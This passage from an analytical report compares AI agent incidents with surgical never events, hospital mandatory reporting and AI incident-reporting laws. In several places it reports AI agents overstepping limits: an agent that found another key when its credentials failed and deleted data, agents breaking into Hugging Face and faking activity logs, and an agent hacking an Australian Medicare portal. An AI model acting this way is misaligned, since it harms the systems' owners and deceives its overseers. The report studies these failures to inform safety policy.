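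Ownership is harder to establish for agents than for ordinary software. The database's main fields name the AI system's developer and deployer. In the PocketOS incident, Railway was neither, yet it was the company that could add a delay to every API deletion, and only Crane could remove the key from his own files. An agent registry would need a field for whoever can prevent the next case, and that field would sometimes need more than one name.

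For the part that belonged to Railway, a useful entry would have been short. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April 2026 had already described the problem on the support forum:

- **Causal pattern:** A single API request permanently deletes a storage volume, while the same deletion through the dashboard is recoverable for 48 hours.
- **Fix:** Apply the 48-hour delay to API requests.
- **Owner:** Railway.
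- **Check:** Delete a test volume through the API and restore it the next day.

Even so, an entry made that day with the typical federal deadline of two to three weeks would have been due between 27 April and 4 May, after PocketOS lost its volume on 24 April. A registry for agents would need shorter deadlines for faults that let one request destroy both live data and its backups.

Companies may be reluctant to supply such entries. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to the US standards agency NIST, observes that accident records can improve safety but can also be used as evidence in a product-liability case. Security is commercially simpler because companies already work together on vulnerabilities. Publishing the unsafe setting without the accident that exposed it could avoid the liability problem. The entry for Railway does not have to name a victim or describe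 what an agent did, and anyone could have written it before the first customer lost any data.

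## Long-run counts: surgical never events

Surgery already has much of what the AI incident catalogues lack. Errors such as operating on the wrong side of a patient or leaving an object inside one have official names, English hospitals must report them, and operating teams have had standard checks against them for about twenty years. These errors still happen, which shows that a failure can persist when everyone knows about it and the main remedy is a rule.

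### The errors and the checks against them

Wrong-site surgery is an operation on the wrong part of the body, although the term is broader in official counts. NHS England (2026) listed 166 cases between April 2025 and March 2026. These included 68 injections or nerve blocks (anaesthetic that numbs one area) in the wrong place, 40 other procedures on the wrong side or site, and 17 procedures meant for another patient.

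A retained foreign object is something a team unintentionally leaves inside a patient. The 121 English cases in the same year included 53 swabs, 26 guide wires (thin wires that steer a tube into place) and 22 surgical instruments, counting broken-off parts.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made a set of checks called the Universal Protocol compulsory on 1 July 2004. Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009), in *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, describe its three steps:

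1. Before the patient enters the operating room, staff check the patient's identity, the planned procedure and the site against the records and the consent form.
2. A member of the surgical team, ideally the lead surgeon, marks the site on the skin with a permanent pen.
3. Immediately before the operation, the whole team stops and confirms the same three facts. This pause is the "time-out".

Nurses count swabs, needles and instruments, and repeat the count before the surgeon closes the wound, to avoid leaving objects inside the patient. If the counts differ, the team searches for the missing item, using an X-ray if necessary. Some hospitals also use swabs with radio tags that a detector can find inside the body.

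The World Health Organization (WHO) combined such checks in its surgical checklist, which came out of a programme it began in 2007. Surgical teams go through the checklist before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and at the end, when they confirm the counts. All UK hospitals were supposed to be using it by February 2010 (Panesar, Noble and colleagues, 2011, *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery*). Revised national standards relaunched it in January 2023 (NHS England, *Never Events policy and framework*).

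Apart from the radio tags, these are all administrative controls.

### Counts in England and the United States

England's annual number of never events has barely changed. NHS England's *Never Events* (2025) gives a final figure of 401 never events of all kinds for 2022/23, and The Independent's *New data lifts lid on extent of NHS surgical mistakes* reports more than 400 for 2024/25. The provisional figure for 2025/26 is 403. *Identification of Common Themes from Never Events Data Published by NHS England* (2021) found 3,247 between 2012 and 2020, or about 406 a year if that period covers eight financial years.

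In the US, The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers reports that hospitals send in voluntarily, and OR Manager gives the equivalent figures for 2016. Some places, including Pennsylvania, make reporting compulsory. Claims Journal's *Pa. Hospitals Report Surgery Errors Caught Every Day But Many Occur* (2007) gives the state's first results, and *Wrong-site surgery in Pennsylvania during 2015–2019* (Yonash and Taylor, 2020) counts the same kind of error a decade later.

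| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHS England | All never events, compulsory reports | 401 (2022/23) | 403 (2025/26) |
| The Joint Commission | Wrong surgery, voluntary reports | 104 (2016) | 127 (2024) |
| The Joint Commission | Retained objects, voluntary reports | 120 (2016) | 119 (2024) |
| Pennsylvania | Wrong-site surgery, compulsory reports | About 70 a year (2004–2006) | About 74 a year (2015–2019) |

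The Joint Commission's 2024 figure for wrong surgery includes about 11 wrong implants, which the 2016 category does not mention, so the like-for-like rise is probably smaller. Pennsylvania's figures are more striking because they begin almost exactly when the Universal Protocol became compulsory and are about the same more than ten years later. There is no count from before 2004, so we can't tell whether the protocol caused an initial drop. Yonash (2026), in a study of Pennsylvania's reports from 2015 to 2024, describes the problem as persisting despite decades of effort.

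Malpractice payments, by contrast, fell. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, analysed a US government file of payments made on behalf of physicians. The file holds 15,196 reports since September 1990 that involve a retained object, the wrong body part, the wrong patient, or the wrong procedure or treatment. From 2004 to 2025, the yearly number of these reports fell by an average of 4.1% a year, or almost 60% in total.

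Malpractice payments of every kind were also falling, but Bettis and colleagues found that these four kinds fell faster. The four kinds made up 3.98% of all physicians' reports in 2004 and 3.05% in 2025. However, the decline seems to have ended some years ago, which an average over 21 years doesn't show. There were 235 reports in 2019, 189 in 2021 and 254 in 2025, and the share of all reports was lower in 2019 (2.72%) than in 2025.

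### Why the sources disagree

The US file records a case only if a patient makes a claim, somebody pays it, and the payment names an individual practitioner. Any of these can change while surgeons make just as many mistakes. Many states passed laws that limited malpractice claims. More surgeons also became employees, and the share of US physicians in private practice fell from about 60% in 2012 to about 42% in 2024. When a hospital settles a claim entirely in its own name, the payment is not reported. Bettis and colleagues could not test how much the shift to employment mattered, because the file does not record who employed the physician.

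Half of the reports in the file arrive three or more years after the error, so much of the 2025 figure concerns operations from 2022 or earlier. The counts are also imprecise, because one operation can produce several reports and the "wrong procedure or treatment" category includes mistakes unrelated to surgery.

Hospitals choose whether to report events to the Joint Commission. It received 12% more reports of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, so some of the rise in surgical reports may reflect better reporting. The Joint Commission warns readers not to infer trends. Compulsory reporting reduces this problem, but staff still have to recognise the event and classify it correctly. NHS England excluded 13 of the 416 events that hospitals had labelled as never events in 2025/26 because they did not appear to meet the definition.

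Suppose surgeons make 1,000 such errors every year. If the share that leads to a payment in a physician's name falls from 25% to 10%, payments drop from 250 to 100. If the share that hospitals report voluntarily rises from 8% to 10%, reports rise from 80 to 100. The payment data would show a 60% fall and the hospital reports a 25% rise, even though the number of errors stayed the same.

England has also changed its list, removing wrong tooth extraction because dentists and safety experts concluded that the barriers against it were too weak. The consultation document dates the change to 2018, but the policy page says it took effect on 1 April 2021, so anyone comparing totals from around those years needs to know which date the counts followed. There may soon be another break in the series, because hospitals can now report never events through a second national system. NHS England (2026) combined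 reports from the two systems for April to June 2026, removed 14 duplicates and counted 93 events, compared with 102 in the same months of 2025.

### What the missing denominators prevent

None of these totals comes with the number of operations, so the risk per operation in England could have risen or fallen while the count stayed steady.

Researchers' estimates of rates for particular places and periods differ widely. Moppett and Moppett estimated one surgical never event in about 16,000 operations in England. A study of a US malpractice insurer, cited by Stahel and colleagues, found 25 wrong-site operations among 2.8 million, or one in about 113,000. In California, Cohen and colleagues calculated one surgical never event in 200,000 operations, but they counted only cases in which the state had penalised the hospital. The California rate is about a twelfth of the English one, but this doesn't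 show that Californian surgeons were more careful, because the definitions and an event's chance of being counted both differed.

The hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration have a rarer kind of record, which counts both errors and operations over many years. In *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*, Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) found that the rate of the most serious category of error fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 operations between 2000 and 2017. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), although the final rate amounts to only about two cases a year. The hospitals also rated the seriousness of their own errors.

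Over part of the same period, the rate of all reported operating-room errors rose from 0.4 per 10,000 operations in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017, probably because of a change in reporting. From 2010 the rules clearly required hospitals to report implanting an out-of-date lens, and 52 such cases followed. If all 52 happened in operating rooms, the rate without them would be about 0.37, slightly below the earlier figure. Even a rate with a good denominator can therefore show a misleading trend if the definition of an error changes.

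The veterans' hospitals relied mainly on rules, training and a quarterly review of every reported error. They sent the lessons from each review to surgical leaders in all 18 regions. Their record is evidence that administrative controls and shared information can reduce serious errors when one organisation keeps working at it. It doesn't prove this, because there was no comparison group and surgery changed in other ways over those 17 years.

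### Evidence on the checks themselves

Pennsylvania's hospitals reported 427 wrong-site events in the first two and a half years of the Universal Protocol. Staff caught 253 before the operation began, and 174 went ahead. Stahel and colleagues cite an analysis of these reports which found that a formal time-out had failed to prevent the error in 31 cases. That is about 18% of the operations that went ahead, not the time-out's failure rate. To calculate that rate, researchers would also need the number of errors that time-outs caught.

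A time-out can fail when the mistake is already in the documents. Stahel and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures result from errors made before the patient reaches the hospital, such as a mislabelled X-ray or a clinic letter that names the wrong side. A team can then carefully confirm that everything matches and still operate on the wrong knee. Similarly, at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev looked at the destroy command and approved it without knowing that the agent had loaded the wrong state file.

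The marks on the skin can also be misread or lost. An "X" may mean "cut here" or "not here", and ordinary ink washes off when staff clean the skin. In one case an intern marked a dressing, which came off before surgery. A surgeon with the initials N.O. should not sign the site, because the initials could be read as "no". Some places, such as teeth and internal organs, are difficult or impossible to mark, and a mark on a patient's back does not guarantee that the surgeon reaches the right vertebra.

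Panesar and colleagues tried to estimate how many errors the WHO checklist could prevent. They took all 316 orthopaedic incidents that staff in England had reported as wrong-site surgery in 2008 and found that 183 were not wrong-site incidents. Two reviewers then judged how likely the checklist was to have prevented each of the remaining 133.

| Type of incident | Number | Preventable by the checklist |
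| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong side on the consent form | 52 | 4 |
| Wrong side on the operating list | 51 | 0 |
| Nerve block on the wrong side | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong side marked on the patient | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong prosthesis | 5 | 5 |
| Surgery on the wrong side | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong patient | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 133 | 28 (21%) |

The 21% understates the checklist's potential to prevent harm. Most of the other incidents were paperwork errors that staff caught before they hurt anyone, and a check in the operating room comes too late to prevent them. Of the 12 incidents that caused harm, the reviewers thought the checklist would have prevented 10. But 12 is a very small number, and the reviewers were imagining what would have happened if a team had used the checklist, presumably as intended.

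Later counts suggest that teams often do not use the checklist that way, or that it works less well than the reviewers expected. The reviewers judged that it would have stopped every wrong-side nerve block, yet England recorded 38 wrong-site blocks in 2025/26, about 15 years after the checklist became standard. The checklist may still prevent many more than 38 a year, but nobody counts the errors it catches.

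US investigators often find that the team carried out the check poorly. In the veterans' hospitals, problems with the time-out were the most common root cause, at 28% of the 507 causes investigators listed. Some wrote that the team had held a time-out, but not "mindfully". Stahel and colleagues warn that the protocol can become a ritual, and that adding items such as antibiotics to the time-out makes this worse by distracting from its main purpose.

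Regulators tend to respond to failed rules by asking for more of them. Cohen and colleagues examined 129 improvement plans that California required after surgical errors. Of these, 119 included monitoring whether staff followed policy and 84 included revising the policy, but only 32 included new equipment. The state could also fine a hospital $75,000 for a first violation and up to $125,000 for a third. Of the 91 hospitals with a surgical penalty, 27 had more than one. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the fines reduced repeat violations.

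### Which events have strong barriers

In 2021, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety problems in the English health service, reviewed ten of its own investigations into never events, covering seven categories. HSIB concluded that some of the official barriers were neither strong nor systemic, so the events were not "wholly preventable". It recommended revising the list and paying for work to find stronger barriers. The hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, had raised similar doubts in 2018.

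NHS England responded by assigning each type of event a main barrier, using published research and expert groups. The table combines NHS England's ranking with the counts for two recent years.

| Type of event | Main barrier | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen patient connected to an air flowmeter | Elimination | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong strength of midazolam | Substitution | 0 | 2 |
| Fall from a poorly restricted window | Engineering | 3 | 3 |
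| Scalding | Engineering | 1 | 2 |
| Trapped in bed rails | Engineering | 1 | 1 |
| Overdose of methotrexate | Engineering | 2 | 1 |
| Insulin overdose from an abbreviation | Engineering | 0 | 1 |
| Concentrated potassium given by mistake | Engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Shower or curtain rail that does not collapse | Engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Chemotherapy injected into the spine, or insulin drawn from a pen | Engineering | 0 | 0 |
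| **All events with strong barriers** | | **17** | **11** |
| Wrong-site surgery | People | 178 | 166 |
| Retained foreign object | People | 100 | 121 |
| Wrong implant | People | 43 | 50 |
| Misplaced feeding tube | People | 32 | 16 |
| Medicine given by the wrong route | People | 17 | 17 |
| Insulin overdose from the wrong device | People | 7 | 13 |
| Incompatible blood or organ | People | 7 | 9 |
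| **All events that rely on people** | | **384** | **392** |

Events whose prevention relies on people made up 97% of the total in 2025/26. NHS England found that the types of event that had become less common were mostly those with strong barriers, while the others stayed "relatively static". It concluded that putting an event on the list does not by itself make it rarer.

The two years in the table support this only partly. Events with strong barriers fell from 17 to 11, but without the air flowmeters they rose from 9 to 10. NHS England was looking at a longer period, but its consultation document gives figures only for the air flowmeters, so readers have to compare its annual reports to find any other successes. Cases of misplaced feeding tubes halved without a strong barrier, which does not fit the pattern, though some of the fall may be chance and the later figures are provisional.

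Besides their barriers, the types of event differ in how hard they are to prevent and how often they could happen. A hospital can throw away an air flowmeter, but a surgeon operating on a left knee will always be able to cut the right one. Wrong-site surgery may persist because it is harder to prevent by any means, rather than because hospitals chose a weak measure. Surgeons also perform millions of operations a year, while few patients ever receive chemotherapy into the spine. A fall in the count after hospitals introduce a barrier is therefore better evidence that the barrier works than a low count alone, which is poor evidence.

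Strong barriers also protect patients only where somebody has installed them. In all three window falls in 2025/26, the device that limits how far the window opens was missing or had failed. Three of the people-reliant types have an engineering control that works only after someone makes the right choice. For example, special syringes for oral medicine do not fit a line into a vein, but a nurse has to pick one up first. Hospitals recorded 15 cases of oral medicine given into a vein in 2025/26. Railway's narrower keys had the same weakness, because they could limit an agent only if the customer chose to use one of them.

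### The future of the list

NHS England consulted in 2024 on what should happen to the never events list. Its *Never Events framework* reports that only 8% of respondents thought the current system was effective and 66% considered it unfit for purpose. *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* breaks down the 864 responses: 8% wanted no change, 18% wanted to abolish the list, 26% wanted to keep only events with strong barriers, and 48% wanted a new system that would not require events to be wholly preventable. The 66% matches the combined vote for abolition and a new system.

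The consultation responses show what people in the health service think, but they don't measure whether the list reduced errors. The respondents chose to take part, and the consultation document presented the arguments for change before they answered. Their main complaint was that the name "never event" implies blame. If an event is supposed never to happen when staff do their jobs, any occurrence looks like somebody's failure, even when the staff followed every rule.

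HSIB's successor now wants to abolish the list, because events may not be wholly preventable "even with system focused controls in place". The CQC prefers a new system. NHS England also favoured the new system when it published the result on 16 September 2025, and it began a "discovery phase" that it hoped to finish within six months. Its July 2026 data report still used the 2018 list and described the discovery phase as the current step.

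The US has already softened its language. In January 2026 the Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum aligned their separate lists around 28 events. Jacobs (2026) describes these events as "largely preventable", which can include wrong-site surgery without implying that hospitals can eliminate it.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The CQC told the consultation that healthcare inherently depends on people, whereas other safety-critical industries can automate most of their strong barriers and keep people as the last line of defence. AI agents are more like those industries in this respect. A database host can automatically refuse or delay a deletion, and most agents can do their work without permission to delete live data. The persistence of wrong-site surgery is therefore a reason to doubt that rules and reminders will work for agents, but it doesn't imply that agent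 failures are as hard to prevent as surgical ones.

Surgeons also differ from one another. Each has to learn the protocol, and retraining one doesn't retrain the others. Copies of a model are identical when they start work, so a developer can correct a fault once and replace every copy it runs. Suppliers of other software can do something similar. Railway introduced its delay for all its customers with one change, while English hospitals had to replace and discard their air flowmeters one hospital at a time.

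The same uniformity can spread a fault to every customer at once. It also makes second opinions less useful, because a second copy of a model is more likely to miss what the first one missed. In a surgical time-out, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses have different training and may notice different things. Copies of the same model can still behave differently, however. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, models did harm in some sessions with a hazard and not in others, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

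An agent may also search for a way around a barrier, which a nurse whose syringe does not fit is unlikely to do. When the PocketOS agent's credentials failed, it found a key in another file. A barrier that works for hospital staff may therefore not stop an agent if there is another route to the same action.

Finally, the surgical record covers about twenty years of much the same operations and checks. AI developers replace their models within months and the use of agents is growing quickly, so comparing incident counts before and after a new safeguard would mix its effect with the effects of a new model and more users. But a software supplier can switch a safeguard on for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves within weeks, which is much harder to arrange with surgical teams.

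## Long-run counts: mandatory reporting in hospitals and in AI law

A legal duty to report should reduce repeat incidents if organisations would otherwise keep quiet about their failures and if somebody acts on the reports. Minnesota has had such a duty for hospitals since 2003. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws with reporting duties for AI developers, but these laws cover very few of the incidents that AI agents have caused.

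### Minnesota's law

Minnesota was the first US state to require reports of every event on a national list of serious medical errors and to publish the results for each hospital. The list had 27 kinds of event at first and now has 29. They include wrong-site surgery, objects left inside patients after surgery, falls that cause serious injury, and severe pressure ulcers (bedsores).

The hospital or surgical centre must carry out a root cause analysis of each event and put a remedy in place. The state's health commissioner reviews the reports, analyses and remedies and advises hospitals on improvements, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events in Minnesota* (2019). Each report therefore comes with a cause, a remedy and a responsible organisation, which most entries in the voluntary AI catalogues lack.

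### What the counts show

Minnesota hospitals and surgical centres reported 301 adverse health events in 2009 and 384 in 2018. The total reached 572 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events in Minnesota* (2023), and 624 in 2024, according to its news release *Reported adverse health events see slight increase in 2024* (2025). The department's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) shows a fall to 589 the following year. Each reporting year runs from October to October.

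| Reporting year | All events | Wrong-site surgery | Retained objects | Pressure ulcers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 301 | 27 | 38 | 122 |
| 2013 | 258 | 16 | 27 | 95 |
| 2017 | 342 | 36 | 27 | 120 |
| 2018 | 384 | 24 | 33 | 147 |
| 2021 | 508 | 28 | 36 | 217 |
| 2022 | 572 | 30 | 36 | 290 |

Part of the early rise occurred because Minnesota added four kinds of event to its reporting list from the 2014 reporting year, including the loss of an irreplaceable tissue sample. These accounted for 42 of the 384 events in 2018. Without them, the increase from 2009 to 2018 is 14% instead of 28%.

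The later rise is mostly due to pressure ulcers, which account for 143 of the 188 additional events between 2018 and 2022. The Minnesota Department of Health attributes much of the increase to the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients spent longer in intensive care and hospitals had fewer staff to turn them in bed. Events in the four surgical categories rose only from 82 to 87, so the total is a poor guide to whether surgeons were making more mistakes.

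Wrong-site surgery and retained objects show no lasting improvement. Wrong-site cases averaged about 27 a year in 2009–2012, 25 in 2013–2017 and 26 in 2018–2022. Retained objects averaged 35, 27 and 33 a year over the same periods. The state's reports give slightly different wrong-site figures for a few early years, but the pattern is the same.

### The fall in wrong-site procedures in 2018

In 2018 Minnesota's hospitals focused on preventing wrong-site procedures, and cases fell by a third, from 36 to 24. The health commissioner presented this as a highlight of the year, but the report itself noted that the number varied a lot from year to year.

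The fall didn't last. Hospitals reported 21 cases in 2019, then 28, 28 and 30. The improvement also looked larger than it was because it was measured from 36, the highest count since reporting began. If the expected number had been 30 in both years, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 or more about one time in seven. The campaign may have helped for a year or two, but these numbers are too small to show it.

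Something similar had happened with retained objects. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events in Minnesota* (2016) listed them among the areas of "sustained improvement" when their count fell to a record low of 22. Three years later the count was back at 33.

### The same causes in 2019 and 2026

The 2019 report traced many wrong-site procedures to a poorly performed time-out, the team's final check before surgery. Nobody had marked the skin in 20% of the cases that required it, and when there was a mark, the team failed to look at it 20% of the time. Hospitals that had performed the wrong procedure reported completing a time-out in every case, but in 13% of those cases the team kept working during it.

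A committee spent nearly two years developing a revised time-out, which the Minnesota Department of Health planned to introduce across the state in summer 2019. The 2026 chartbook lists "drift in Time Out process" first among the common causes of wrong-site and wrong-procedure cases. Drift means that staff gradually stop following a procedure strictly. The chartbook also lists drift in how carefully staff count items as a cause of retained objects.

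Broken items fell from a third of retained objects in 2018 to 15% in the latest period, while packing that staff had meant to remove later rose from a third to 40%. A count at the end of an operation cannot catch this packing, because it is supposed to stay in the patient for another day. Its removal depends on a later order, and the Minnesota Department of Health chartbook lists missing orders among the causes.

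The recurring causes fit the explanation based on weak remedies, since only a fifth of the remedies in 2018 were of a kind the state ranks as strong. But the 2026 list does not give the share of cases that involved drift, so drift could have become less common and still appear on it. The lists also depend on hospitals' investigations of their own mistakes, and an investigator who expects to find a careless time-out will probably find one.

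### More errors or more reports

As with the Joint Commission's voluntary reports, some of Minnesota's rise may reflect better reporting, which the state has encouraged for years. By 2015 it had tested hospital staff six times on which sample cases the law required them to report. The Minnesota Department of Health warns that a higher count does not necessarily mean a hospital is less safe.

Changes to the reporting rules can affect the counts even more. In 2008 Minnesota began to count pressure ulcers whose depth staff could not determine, and reports rose from 43 to 122 in a year. Reported falls rose from 4 to 95 when the law began to cover falls that caused serious injury, not only those that caused death.

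Better reporting could explain the whole increase from 384 events in 2018 to 624 in 2024 only if hospitals left at least 38% of events unreported in 2018, when the law was already 15 years old. That is possible, but some evidence suggests that care also became more dangerous. Events that caused death or serious injury rose from 129 to 238 over the same period, and severe harm is harder to overlook. This evidence is uncertain, though, because hospitals may have changed how they rate severity. They classed one retained object as a serious injury in 2018, but 19 in the fifteen months to December 2025.

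The number of operations would help in calculating error rates, but the published figures don't form a consistent series. The 2019 report gives 3.2 million surgeries and invasive procedures in a year, while the news release on 2024 gives 621,205 surgeries, up from 572,031 in 2023. The first figure includes many smaller procedures, so error rates based on the two sources would suggest a large rise in risk that came from the change of denominator.

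Two kinds of study could separate errors from reporting:

- **Checks against patient records.** Reviewers read a random sample of records, look for events that the hospital should have reported, and calculate the share it did report. Dividing the official count by that share gives an estimate of the true number. Repeating the exercise every few years would show whether the true number had changed. Minnesota's tests with sample cases measure what staff know about the law, which is different from what they report.
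- **Comparisons of states with and without a duty.** These need an outcome that both groups of states record in the same way, since a state without a duty has no compulsory reports to compare. The national file of malpractice payments that Bettis and colleagues used could serve, although payments depend on each state's malpractice law as well as on errors.

Minnesota's annual reports contain neither kind of study. Federal hospitals in the state are not covered by the law, but they make a poor comparison group because the veterans' hospitals have their own reporting system. Minnesota's record is therefore not strong evidence either way on whether the law made care safer. It does show that a state can require reports and investigations for more than twenty years without a visible fall in wrong-site surgery.

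In a 2015 survey, 60% of hospitals that had used the state's safety alerts called them very useful and 38% somewhat useful, but only 40% of the organisations had replied. The best result in the 2019 report comes from four hospitals that cut pressure ulcers by 71% during a year-long joint programme, while the state's total rose. These hospitals may have been unusually motivated, but the programme gave them practical help with the problem, which a duty to report does not do by itself.

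### What AI law requires

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

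1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

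New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the trade news site The Paypers, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

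The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties, one for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or hiring, and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report, and when | What counts | Who receives the report | What must happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | No required repair |
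| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | State government | No required repair |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | State government | No required repair; yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | National authorities | The provider must investigate and correct the fault |
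| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, without undue delay | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer must report possible corrective measures |

The three state AI laws are much weaker than Minnesota's hospital law. According to Arnold and Llerena, the AI laws require little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary. A Minnesota hospital that leaves a swab in a patient must report it even if the patient comes to no harm, and must investigate the cause. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a company has no such duty under the state AI laws unless the case fits one of the four narrow definitions.

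OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face was the first public test of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth definition could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that the required increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet. On 10 August, an official from the emergency office told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR and another research group found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, but the incident would still have to meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

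A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law's scope, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This reflects a reasonable concern, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. But under the current definitions, California could easily receive no reports in a year with many break-ins, so nobody could tell from a count of zero whether developers had become safer.

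Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report a wider range of events, including some that have not yet caused harm, but do less work for each report. A developer could send a short notice at once and a full account after dealing with the incident, or combine minor cases in a periodic report. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate. Without it, the company decides what outsiders may examine. METR and its partner had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem,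 and their access covered only 18 days in June and July, which left out the warnings in May.

California does receive some information before anything goes wrong, because large developers must send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could cover agents in training, which caused most of the known break-ins. However, Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit what agencies can share from such assessments, so another developer with the same weakness might never hear of it.

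### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, which Services Australia runs. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

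Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
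| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

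None of the AI laws in the table would clearly have required an earlier report. The breach caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agent tricked a server in Australia, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI, so California's fourth definition probably does not apply either. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, and their laws were not yet in force. The EU's definition requires a kind of serious harm that nobody has reported in this case, and its AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Any report under these laws would have gone to authorities in California or the EU rather than to the Australian government.

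A broader law could have required OpenAI to notify the victim of any unauthorised entry. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest. If the deadline had run from that date, a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by two weeks and a 72-hour limit by 26 days. Earlier notice would have been worthwhile, because the flaw in the portal was still there for somebody else to exploit. But 54 of the 83 days before the email had already passed by 12 August. Better monitoring could have shortened that period, which a deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could not have affected.

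Neither deadline would have prevented the breach. A duty to report near misses might have, since OpenAI's staff saw agents using forbidden internet access around 26 May. A report within 15 days would have been due on about 10 June, nine days before the agent entered the portal. But the report would have helped only if somebody had made OpenAI fix the problem and the fix had covered the Medicare agent, which may have had web access for its research.

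The Australian government did not learn of the breach from news of a similar case either. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, publicised the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning about AI agents. At the time, no Australian agency knew that an agent from the same company had been inside a government website five weeks earlier.

Part of the delay occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

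Services Australia has its own legal duty to report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator. Auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 such breaches (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If that law sets a deadline for developers, the first email could arrive sooner, but officials would still need to read it and pass it on.

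## Reviews of safety measures: the hierarchy of controls and its critics

An organisation that learns of an incident still has to choose a remedy. The hierarchy of controls predicts that measures that work whatever people do will prevent more harm than measures that need people to behave correctly. NHS England relied on this prediction when it sorted never events by their main barrier. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, 483 safety specialists in English healthcare completed a national course that encouraged them to use the hierarchy to decide which actions to prefer.

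### What the Campbell review found

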